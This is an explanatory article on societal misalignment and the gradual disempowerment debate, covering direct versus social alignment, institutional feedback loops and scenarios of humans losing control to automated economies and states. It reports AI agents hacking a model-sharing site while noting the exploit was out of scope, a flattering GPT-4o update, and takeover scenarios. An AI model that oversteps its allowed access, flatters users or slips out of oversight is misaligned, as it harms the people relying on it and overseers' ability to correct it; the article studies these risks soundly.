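# Societal misalignment: how AI could gradually erode collective decision-making

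## What societal misalignment is and how it differs from a misaligned model

Societal misalignment is the drift of institutions, markets and public debate away from what the people who live with them want. The name comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A society can become misaligned even when every AI system involved works as its makers intended.

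In a thought experiment, a town plans a bypass and asks residents for written comments. Everyone has to prove their identity, so nobody can comment twice or invent neighbours. Most residents have an AI model draft their comments, but each comment is lawful and states its sender's real view. Officials used to take a long, well-argued letter as a sign that somebody had spent an evening writing it, and a thick pile of such letters as a sign that the town cared. Now a resident with a mild preference and a resident who will lose her garden send equally polished pages. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of this case, in which fluency, structure and volume no longer indicate effort or strength of feeling, and officials misread the public even though every submission is admissible. The example is useful because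 nobody in it has cheated and no model has malfunctioned. How closely real floods of comments resemble it is a separate, empirical question.

### Misaligned models and misaligned institutions

Model misalignment, the more familiar worry, occurs when an individual AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. For example, in 2026 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes from the investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, that its peers were doing it, and that they should continue.

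Intent alignment is a narrower idea. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a system as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers motive but not competence. An assistant who buys apples because she thinks her employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. The definition also doesn't address whether what the operator wants is good for anyone else.

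*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a much broader use of "misaligned", in which a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable social trends. By that definition, all the models that drafted the bypass comments are misaligned, even though no developer could find the fault by inspecting any one of them. Großmann objects to inferring misalignment from outcomes, because almost any bad result can look unintended afterwards, which makes the charge impossible to refute. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000, just as its users wished. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, a test based on outcomes would classify that system as misaligned in hindsight. Großmann would set the target in advance and treat harm to society as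 a separate matter.

Societal misalignment occurs when the outcomes an institution, market or public forum produces drift further from what the people it affects want, whether or not any AI model in it is misaligned.

### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses economics to draw a closely related distinction. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects other people. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference comes from externalities, the economists' term for uncompensated effects on people who never agreed to them.

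In one of their examples, Ted builds a system to screen résumés and leaves race out of the data because he wants no racial bias. The system uses names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its results are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted did not get what he wanted. In another, Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and changes nothing. He got what he wanted, so the failure is social. If Mark were instead dismayed by the polarisation, the same system with the same effects would be a direct failure, because he gave it too narrow a goal.

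Direct alignment, in this sense, is somewhat broader than intent alignment. Korinek and Balwit count botched implementation as a direct alignment failure, but note that definitions based on what a system is trying to do would exclude it. Social alignment does not require eliminating every externality. Society might still choose, on balance, to have a system that creates a lot of value and displaces some jobs.

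The two failures call for different repairs. Ted will fix his screener once he knows about the problem. Mark has no reason to change anything, so others have to give him one through laws, taxes or social pressure. Sometimes the necessary rule does not exist yet because nobody used to need it. Korinek and Balwit give surveillance as an example. When watching people took a great deal of labour, governments watched only high-value targets, so a law against watching everybody would have been redundant. The bypass consultation similarly relied on the effort of writing a letter, though no regulation mentioned it, and that effort disappeared without anyone deciding to remove it.

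Social alignment does not correspond exactly to societal misalignment, though, because Korinek and Balwit ask whether an AI system is aligned with society. In the consultation, the failure lies in the process as a whole and can't be attributed to an AI system, since each drafted comment has a negligible effect on the officials' ability to learn what the town thinks.

### What an institution is for

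Calling a consultation misaligned assumes that it has a proper function, but people disagree about what institutions are for. Korinek and Balwit face the same difficulty with "the goals of society". The Marquis de Condorcet observed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, short of making one person dictator, no voting rule that meets a few modest conditions can always avoid this kind of problem. So no voting rule of this kind can be relied on to produce a complete ranking of what society wants.

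They settle for a partial ordering, in which people may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. A system violates social alignment only when it goes against a ranking that people generally agree on. Where people are divided, the standard either doesn't apply or leaves operators free to choose. For instance, firms may take each other's customers, and society accepts the damage as part of competition.

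The same approach works for institutions. Residents of the town disagree about the bypass, but nearly all of them would agree that officials ought to be able to tell whether the town cares about it. If a consultation no longer lets officials tell, it has stopped doing part of its job, whichever side describes that job. Larger groups agree on less, so the approach gives them a less detailed standard. Großmann raises a related objection to attempts to replace shared values with a fair process, which is that they move the argument to what counts as fair.

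Institutions can also influence which goals people manage to state at all. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives schooling as an example. Political pressure puts the focus on standardised test scores, policy debate then centres on raising them, and the wish for creative or well-rounded citizens never becomes a demand that anyone could act on. Social platforms translate a user's desire for connection into daily active users, then advertising impressions, then quarterly revenue. If institutions have already filtered people's stated goals in this way, agreement on those goals is weaker evidence of what people want than it seems.

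Subject to these cautions, the two kinds of alignment can combine in four ways. The examples of Ted and Mark come from Korinek and Balwit, but the end of Ted's story and the AI tutor are invented here for illustration.

| | Institution aligned | Institution misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Model aligned** | A shop's recommender fills in a customer's usual grocery order. The customer saves time and the shop makes a sale. | Mark's recommender raises engagement, as he told it to, and polarises users. Mark changes nothing. |
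| **Model misaligned** | Ted's screener brings back the bias he tried to exclude. His firm wants fair hiring, discovers the bias and withdraws the tool. | A school system that lives by test scores buys an AI tutor to teach mathematics. The tutor feeds pupils the answers, scores rise, and nobody looks further. |

The categories have no sharp boundaries. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, prefers to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. Ted's firm stays in the left-hand column only because it catches the mistake. Had it never checked, the applicants he turned away would have seen little difference between his firm and a bad one.

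### Input, processing and feedback

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give a more mechanical account of how an institution keeps to its function. They take it from the political scientists Karl Deutsch and David Easton, who in the 1960s described government as a system that handles information. Citizens send in demands and facts by voting, commenting, suing, protesting or dealing with a government office (input). Legislatures, courts and agencies weigh these and decide (processing). They announce and explain the decision in a form that people can understand, contest and use in the next round (feedback).

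The loop can fail even when each stage runs smoothly, because it depends on each stage affecting the next. In the bypass case, more residents write, and they write more clearly. The officials may read every page and answer every letter. But how strongly residents feel no longer affects what the officials take into account. AI can also weaken the connections between later stages, by moving decisions into systems that officials cannot inspect or that a private supplier controls, and by making the results harder to audit.

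Better models would help with some of these problems. If an AI system's written reasoning does not reflect how it reached an answer, an official cannot check the decision, and alignment research might well fix that. The glut of polished comments would persist however well the models behaved, because it comes from low cost and large scale. Alignment work itself causes some of the problems, as when developers train a model to satisfy its users and it learns to flatter their existing opinions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think research could ease this last kind of problem only by sacrificing some of one good for another.

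They also concede that the loop never worked very well. Organised and wealthy groups have long had more influence than others. This matters for the definition because "further from what people want" is a comparison with an earlier state, which may not have been very good. If the town's consultation drew mainly practised letter-writers, officials already had a distorted picture of what residents wanted. AI drafting could bring in residents whom the consultation used to miss, and the thought experiment can't settle whether officials would end up better or worse informed.

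### Putting a number on misalignment

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, try to measure misalignment as a property of a population and a problem. In the simplest version it is the probability that two agents, drawn at random, hold incompatible goals on some question. The agents can be people or AI systems, and in the worked example one is a company. With weights for how much each agent cares, the score for a problem area *p* and a population of *n* agents is

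misalignment(*p*) = [ Σ c(*i*, *j*) × √(w*ᵢ* × w*ⱼ*) ] ÷ [ *n* × (*n* − 1) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of different agents and counts each pair in both orders. The term c(*i*, *j*) is the conflict between their two goals, from 0 (fully compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive), and w is the weight, from 0 to 1, that an agent gives to the problem. The square root is the geometric mean of the two agents' weights, which lowers a pair's score when either agent gives the problem little weight.

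Their example involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender. When shopping for household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying, the retailer wants to sell stock, and the recommender maximises the value of the customer's basket.

| Pair | Conflict | Weights | Conflict × √(product of weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.324 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.697 |
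| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1.0 | 0.251 |

The last column adds up to 1.272. Counting both orders doubles it to 2.544, and dividing by 3 × 2 gives 0.42. For groceries, where the customer wants convenience at a low price, every conflict is only 0.1 and the score is 0.09. The average over the two areas is 0.26. These inputs are illustrative, so the scores aren't evidence about real shops. The recommender has the same goal in both areas, but that goal conflicts with the customer's much less in groceries than in the other area, so we can't say whether the recommender is aligned without specifying the area.

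The measure has gaps as a gauge of societal misalignment because it captures disagreement, not an institution's failure to respond to it. A large town split evenly over the bypass, with everyone caring fully, scores about 0.5 whether or not the consultation works. (With *k* incompatible goals in equal shares, the score approaches (*k* − 1)/*k* as the population grows.) Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out power and gives every agent an equal chance of being drawn. If a thousand identical customers use the same retailer and recommender, the household score falls from 0.42 to about 0.002, even though each customer faces the same recommender as before. The score falls because nearly every random pair is now two customers who agree.

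The model also describes a single moment, though it can be applied repeatedly over time. Suppose the recommender changes the customer's preferences until she shares its goal of a fuller basket. With the weights unchanged, the score drops to about 0.15, so alignment appears to have improved. Großmann calls this sort of change performative target shift, in which an AI system alters the preferences by which people will later judge it.

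### Earlier versions of the idea

Two essays from 2019 contain much of the later argument. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, since both categories look only at the last step in the chain of causes. They added structural risk, in which a technology changes the situation people have to act in. For example, some historians hold that Europe's railways helped bring on the First World War because their interlocking timetables forced fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this kind of risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Christiano described a slower slide in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning makes it easier to pursue what people can measure,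 such as reported crime, than what they care about, such as actual crime. As optimisation gets stronger, the gap between the two widens, but people really do get richer for a while, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano was describing what happens if intent alignment fails, so the essay anticipates what societal misalignment would look like more than what would cause it. In the comments under the post, Carl Shulman doubted that such a halfway state could last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo things like click-maximising manipulation.

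In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, focuses on processes that continue even when the agents carrying them out change. A group walking to a restaurant gets there even if one member wanders off for a moment or the leaders change places, and Critch thinks competition between firms can be like that. In one of his stories, companies adopt software that automates management, those that hold back fall behind, and the automated firms end up trading mostly with one another, beyond the control of regulators or their own boards. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and the outcome is the same. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down individual systems would not be enough. His story, too, involves model misalignment, since the firms' real objectives are opaque products of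 training that turn out to conflict with human survival. Of the three accounts, only Zwetsloot and Dafoe's describes harm in which every machine does what its operators want.

There are four positions in the debate. The 2025 gradual disempowerment argument is that institutions have served people largely because they needed people's labour, taxes and consent, and that AI could gradually remove that need until the loss cannot be undone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, among others, think that AI already in use is weakening institutions, and that it does not have to replace human labour first. Others, in line with Shulman's comment, expect that aligning individual models would largely prevent the drift, because people could use those models to notice and reverse it. The most hopeful view is that institutions will adapt to AI, and that AI can make them better at finding out what people want.

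## The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, gave the gradual disempowerment argument its name. It argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI never makes a sudden leap and no AI system tries to seize power. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's six authors, told podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated people so well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

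### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from five premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows.

1. Large systems such as governments and economies respond to what people do, and on the whole they produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them in line. One is explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, which comes from the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking.
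3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thinking, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can worsen misalignment in the others.
6. If they become more and more misaligned, especially at the same time, people would probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any way that matters. In the extreme they could not even keep themselves alive.

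Claims 3 and 6 begin with "if", so the list doesn't include the claim that AI will replace people. The authors argue for that separately. They expect machines to become more competitive than humans in almost every role that people now fill, including companionship.

In support of the first claim, 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction from a careers advice organisation, notes that people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived despite wars and pollution. The second claim is more contentious because it explains why this happened. Much explicit control also works only because somebody needs something, so it is not a fully separate safeguard that would survive automation. A strike hurts an employer by reducing output, and a boycott hurts a firm by reducing sales. Even an election depends on officials who count honestly and soldiers who accept the result.

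Kulveit and colleagues say the importance of implicit alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. Even states that seized property, revoked rights or organised genocide still relied on people, which left people with some influence, and systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove this limit on how badly people are treated. The argument is also hard to test, because no earlier society could do without nearly everyone in it.

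### The economy

Most people take part in the economy as both workers and customers. They earn wages, and their spending guides what firms produce. The argument is that competition will push firms to replace workers with AI, and that people who lose their wages will then have less influence over what firms produce.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays with a closely related argument, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine the head of a large company in 2030. A new AI system does any task 20% faster and 10% better than her junior employees. It does one person's work for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%. She may be fond of her staff, but a competitor that switches will undercut her. Drago and Laine expect most firms to start by hiring fewer beginners, since a hiring freeze causes less trouble than mass dismissals. As the systems improve, firms replace the middle ranks and then senior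 managers, and a few boards eventually replace the chief executive. Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement and admit that the last stage is their most speculative.

Institutions' need for people might not decline gradually. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that mix people and machines can reduce their human share smoothly as AI improves. But if the industry has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small further improvement in AI can eliminate all the human-only firms at once.

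The ease of copying AI systems adds to the pressure to replace people. A brilliant researcher takes decades to train, is hard to recognise early on, and may care too much about her own project to work on anyone else's. Once an AI system can do her job, anybody with enough computing power can run a thousand copies. *Gradual Disempowerment* also points out that employing a person brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI systems carry few such costs.

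People may also stop investing in human skill before AI can fully replace it. If a student expects a machine to do the job by the time she qualifies, she has less reason to train, and an employer who expects the same has less reason to teach her. She then falls further behind the machine, which makes the forecast come true. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes a related problem in software, where AI output still needs experienced people to check and maintain it. Firms that cut junior posts save money now but remove the jobs in which people gain that experience.

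None of this necessarily makes people poor. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or become richer while their share of influence shrinks. Restrepo (2025), an economist at Yale, models an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. In the long run, output depends on computing power and labour in a simple way:

output = *a* × *C* + *b* × *L*

Here *C* is computing power, *L* is labour, and *a* and *b* are constants. Each extra unit of labour adds *b* to output regardless of *C*, so the wage settles at *b*, which equals the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Labour's share of output, *bL* ÷ (*aC* + *bL*), still goes to zero as *C* grows. Suppose labour at first produces 60 units and computing power 40. If computing power grows a hundredfold and labour stays the same, workers still earn 60, but out of 4,060. Their share falls from 60% to about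 1.5%, and firms have that much less reason to care what workers want to buy.

Wiblin objected that people own the machines, so the profits would go to human owners, who would be richer than ever. In reply, Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He fears that people could become the nominal owners of a machine economy they neither run nor understand, and would then depend on others to respect their property rights.

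Absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure even basic needs or rights, might come much later. Duvenaud thinks there could first be a long and pleasant period in which goods get cheaper and most people live in luxury. Eventually the machine economy would double so many times that something basic, perhaps land or energy, became scarce again. People would then have to bid against machines for it, and a steady wage wouldn't help much if its price kept rising. Others think absolute disempowerment could come sooner. Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045.

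### Culture

Culture here means the ideas, stories, habits and norms that people pick up from one another. Many harmful ones have spread, but until now every idea has needed people to hold it and pass it on. An ideology that killed or impoverished all its followers would run out of people to spread it, while one that made them healthier or more productive would gain followers and resources. *Gradual Disempowerment* treats this dependence on people as a form of implicit alignment. It works slowly and over whole populations, so it did little to protect the people living under a murderous ideology.

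AI systems can write, recommend, translate and read, so ideas depend less on human minds to spread. If one model drafts a market report, another summarises it and a third places orders based on the summary, an assumption in the report can spread through the whole chain without anybody believing it or living by it. If much of culture came to work this way, the ideas that machines copied most readily would spread most widely, whether or not they were good for people.

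*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working alone will probably have to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before culture is fully automated. If the teams are more productive, they may win even when their work reflects values that their human members would not have expressed on their own. Economically and culturally important work could then drift away from human values while people still appeared to be doing it.

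Under relative disempowerment, people would go on making music and arguing about morals, and might enjoy what they read and watch more than they do now, but they would have less and less influence over which tastes and norms prevailed. Under absolute disempowerment, the prevailing norms would turn against them. Duvenaud imagines a family living happily on an acre of land in a society that has come to see this as criminally decadent, because the same energy and space could support millions of virtual beings that it finds more deserving. This could happen without the machines hating anyone, because the family's view of what matters would carry little weight in that culture.

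### The state

A state that taxes wages has an interest in keeping its people healthy, educated and employed. Kulveit and colleagues expect this interest to fade as tax revenue comes to depend on AI profits, leaving states little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. According to Drago and Laine, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. They would treat a much larger share as a sign that the change was under way.

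Rulers have also needed people to carry out orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak documents or deliberately delay work. Automated weapons and offices would remove these opportunities to resist. Intent alignment gives no protection against this and may make matters worse, since an AI system that reliably does what its operator wants will also obey a tyrant.

Duvenaud argues that democracy arose from competition, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power ended up with better armies and more productive economies. If AI does the fighting and producing, that advantage disappears, and countries that restrict civil liberties may do better. He imagines 30% or 40% of the population having no job and a lot of free time. A government can tolerate people blocking roads when most of them have to work the next day, but he thinks a state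 would collapse if that many people could protest as effectively as they can now.

Wiblin noticed a tension in this, since people with free time and AI help should have more political power than before. Duvenaud answered that their effectiveness would lead the government to crack down. The government would also have less to lose by doing so, because it would no longer need people to move about freely to get to work. This is plausible once a government has dependable automated police, but less convincing for the years before that, when the officers would still be people with unemployed relatives.

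Relative disempowerment of citizens could look like good government for quite a while. Politicians who rely on AI advisers might represent voters better in the short run, and public services might improve. Candidates would promise to protect jobs, but whoever won would find that slowing automation meant falling behind other countries, so the policy would stay the same even as voters kept changing the government. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would stop protecting people's rights or livelihoods, and people would have no way to make it protect them.

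### Mutual reinforcement and shifted burdens

People might hope to use one of these systems to protect themselves in another. A government could tax automation, or a public that valued human work could refuse to buy what machines produce. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one system can also weaken people's protection in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the proceeds on lobbying and on influencing public opinion. If they get the policies they want, they have more to spend next time. A state that uses AI to influence what citizens read and believe can make it harder for them to organise against these changes.

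*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because culture forms the values that people use to govern the economy and the state. Kulveit and colleagues make a more modest claim that doesn't depend on where the spiral starts.

They also warn that fixing the problem in one area can shift the burden to another. Redistribution is the clearest case. Suppose an accountant loses her job to an AI system, and the state taxes AI companies and pays her exactly what she used to earn. Before, her employer needed her work and the state needed the tax on her salary. If the firm treated her badly, she could take her skills elsewhere. Now the state pays her and gets nothing back that it would miss. She can still vote, and shops still want her business, but the state decides how much she has to spend. Her security now depends on the state remaining well governed rather than on the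 economy needing her work.

Automation puts pressure on the state at the same time. The companies that pay the tax have the money and the motive to campaign against it. Drago and Laine add that states compete with one another, so a country that spends its AI taxes on a generous basic income could fall behind one that doesn't. The payments could also set recipients against each other. If the total is fixed, Duvenaud says, recipients are like baby birds cheeping for food, and each has reason to resent the others' education or free speech. He concedes that they could instead campaign together for a larger total. A constitutional right to an income might help, but it would depend on the courts and on a public willing to defend them.

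The argument doesn't show that redistribution is a mistake. 80,000 Hours notes that Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, says governments should pass such laws before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. Acting early would make the law easier to pass, but later governments with less reason to keep it could still repeal it.

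### The intelligence curse and accumulative risk

Drago and Laine give two reasons why powerful organisations care about ordinary people. People bring in money through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. The intelligence curse is the loss of these incentives once AI can do people's work. They compare it to the resource curse, the tendency of states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their people, though they discuss Norway and Oman as exceptions. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because AI doesn't run out and can also replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state must keep loyal.

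Their main fear is that most people will lose out to a few. Talent is hard to buy today, which is one reason outsiders can overtake the rich. If money could buy unlimited AI talent, whoever had capital at that point would keep their advantage permanently. In their best default case, society resembles a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody can rise. In a worse one, AI trillionaires form a permanent aristocracy. In both cases power is concentrated, but people are still in charge "at least for a while". Kulveit and colleagues are more worried that nobody will be in charge. 80,000 Hours illustrates their view with a company board that tries to overrule its AI systems. The share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy, so the board has formal authority but can't use it without hurting the company.

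The difference is partly one of emphasis. Drago and Laine's worst case, human extinction through a slow shift of resources towards AI, is close to the conclusion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Part of their series grew out of Laine's essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which includes a note saying that readers who think it is mainly about inequality between people have missed the broader point about humanity's collective position. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all the work people do.

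*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an abrupt, irreversible collapse. The risk has many sources, and each at first affects only some parts of society. The usual alternative is a decisive catastrophe, in which one superintelligent system rapidly overwhelms everything.

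Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has spread to democracies, and criminals exploit household devices. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that nobody trusts can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The figures are illustrative, not predictions.

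This argument hardly depends on whether institutions need people, since a society could have full employment and still be fragile enough to collapse. The collapse it describes would also be caused partly by criminals and hostile governments, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen with everyone obeying the law. And life would get visibly worse before the collapse, so people would have plenty of warning, even if they were too divided to act on it.

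Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a shock could reach everyone, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and economies did recover from the pandemic.

### Which premises are observations, analogies and forecasts

The steps in the gradual disempowerment argument rest on quite different kinds of support.

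| Step | Kind of premise | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people fairly well (claim 1) | Observation | Longer lives and higher incomes, despite terrible exceptions |
| They do so largely because they rely on people (claim 2) | Historical explanation, supported by analogy | Oil-rich states and the rise of democracy |
| AI will outcompete people in almost every role | Forecast | Trends in AI ability and economic models |
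| Institutions that no longer rely on people will drift away from them (claim 3) | Forecast, drawn from analogy | The same cases as claim 2 |
| AI will follow bad incentives more effectively (claim 4) | Observation extended into a forecast | Existing incentives that already harm people |
| Misalignment spreads between institutions (claim 5) | Observation extended into a forecast | Companies already use wealth to influence policy |
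| People lose influence for good (claim 6) | Forecast | All of the above |

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. The assumption matters more for gradual disempowerment, which requires AI to replace people almost everywhere. Kasirzadeh's scenario could happen with less capable systems, provided there were enough of them where they could do harm.

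Economic models can support the forecast about labour, but they are less useful for predicting what institutions will do afterwards. Restrepo's model predicts what happens to wages, but not whether a government will still enforce the contracts under which people are paid. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit complains that economists writing about AGI tend to assume the basic structure of society stays the same. That is fair, but it makes his own argument depend more on history.

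The conclusion also depends on the loss being permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates losing influence from losing every realistic means of getting it back, and says that dependence on AI need not lead to either. A society might delegate almost everything and still be able to take it back. Kulveit and colleagues think mutual reinforcement makes this unlikely, because each institution that people might use to regain influence would be weakening too.

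The most disputed step is from "institutions no longer need people" to "institutions no longer serve people". The analogies do show that need can matter. Drago and Laine borrow one from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues on how technology affects the kinds of state that can survive. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have the best weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm a large part of the population, and power spread more widely. But Bronze Age rulers still needed farmers. The example is about people becoming more or less useful to their rulers, so we can't learn from it what happens when they are of no use at all.

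Institutions may also serve people for reasons other than need. Societies look after people who will never work again, although those people often have votes and working relatives. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep collecting a small share of the machine economy's output forever. The interview's summary gives his probability of "doom" by 2100 as 70–80%, but that figure covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks it most likely that people will become somewhat disempowered and then lose control of misaligned AI, or that a faster takeover will come first.

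Drago and Laine likewise accept that an incentive doesn't make an outcome certain, since cultures and governments are slow to change. They give three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries: the moral and political ideas of the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and the competitive advantage of having free and educated citizens. AI would take away the third, and they expect it to strengthen the second and affect the first in ways that are hard to predict. How much people stand to lose therefore depends on how much of the improvement came from competitive advantage. Drago and Laine say only that material incentives "greatly boosted" the improvement.

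## The view that present-day AI already weakens institutions

The gradual disempowerment argument is mostly about a future in which institutions no longer need people, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think institutions can get worse well before then. AI that only helps people write, argue and decide already changes how much effort it takes to petition an office, check a rumour or review a decision. Institutions that developed when these tasks took a different amount of effort may stop working properly. A society could then lose some of its ability to form shared judgements and act on them through institutions it can hold to account. This harm doesn't have to be permanent or end in extinction.

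### Seven failure modes

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven ways in which AI can damage the loop of input, processing and feedback that connects citizens to government.

| Failure mode | Where it does damage | Would better alignment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Input: people describe problems in fewer ways | Partly, but alignment training is also a cause |
| Belief reinforcement | Input: people become less willing to revise their views | Partly, but alignment training is also a cause |
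| Congested bureaucracy | Processing: officials receive more than they can read | No |
| Epistemic flood | Processing: claims arrive faster than anyone can check them | Only at the margin |
| Unauditable authority | Feedback: nobody can establish the reasons for a decision | Yes, with part of the problem |
| Normative centralisation | Processing: a developer's values influence official decisions | No, because alignment is the cause |
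| Power concentration | Every stage: citizens lose leverage over institutions | No |

Belief homogenisation and belief reinforcement can happen at the same time. If journalists, lobbyists and voters all draft with a few similar models, they may come to describe a housing shortage in much the same terms. Each person's own assistant, which remembers them and tends to agree with them, may also make them surer of what they already thought should be done about it. Both effects are hard to notice because the conversations are private, whereas a newspaper's rivals can publicly point out when it slants a story.

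Institutions can become congested without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with public records requests, and Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. AI makes this kind of campaign much easier. An epistemic flood creates a similar problem for people who check facts. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters got automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. The calls cost almost nothing to make, but tracing them took an investigation across several states.

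Power concentration is the failure mode closest to the argument about institutions needing people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add a point from the sociologist Michael Mann, who distinguished economic, ideological, military and political sources of power. In the past, people who lost leverage in one area could often use another, as when the threat of unrest restrained a wealthy elite that had captured the government. AI could weaken people's position in all four areas at once. Power concentration also depends more than the other failure modes on AI replacing people. A February 2026 draft, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, listed only the other six, and the case for harm before mass automation rests mainly on those.

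The February draft also claimed that all these risks would persist even if someone solved the alignment problem. The March version dropped that claim and distinguished three relations between alignment and institutional harm.

### Harms that alignment can't prevent

Suppose an office hears appeals against decisions on housing benefit. (The numbers here are invented.) Its five clerks can each decide eight appeals a day, or 40 in total, and about 30 people appeal each day. Then AI cuts the time needed to write an appeal from an evening to a few minutes, and 100 people a day appeal. The backlog grows by 60 a day and reaches 1,200 after 20 working days. The clerks would then need six weeks to clear it, even if nobody else appealed.

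Every appeal may be honest, and some of the new ones probably come from people who had a good case but had previously found the form too daunting. A model that refused to help them would be worse aligned. As the queue grows, each person also has a reason to send extra documents or a second appeal to get noticed, which slows the process for everyone. Game theorists call this a congestion game. The standard example is drivers who each choose the quickest road and end up in the same traffic jam.

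The office could use AI to sort the appeals, but then the system's mistakes would determine whose appeal a clerk reads. It could charge a fee or demand a more complicated form, which would put off the people with the least money and time. It might even ask for a change in the law so that it no longer had to answer everyone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overloaded agencies to drift towards such restrictions unless they find fair ways to authenticate and prioritise what they receive.

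Alignment helps a little more against an epistemic flood, because a model that refuses to imitate a president's voice prevents the crudest attacks. But fact-checkers still have to spend time on plausible material that breaks no rules.

### Harms that alignment methods cause

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered its users. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

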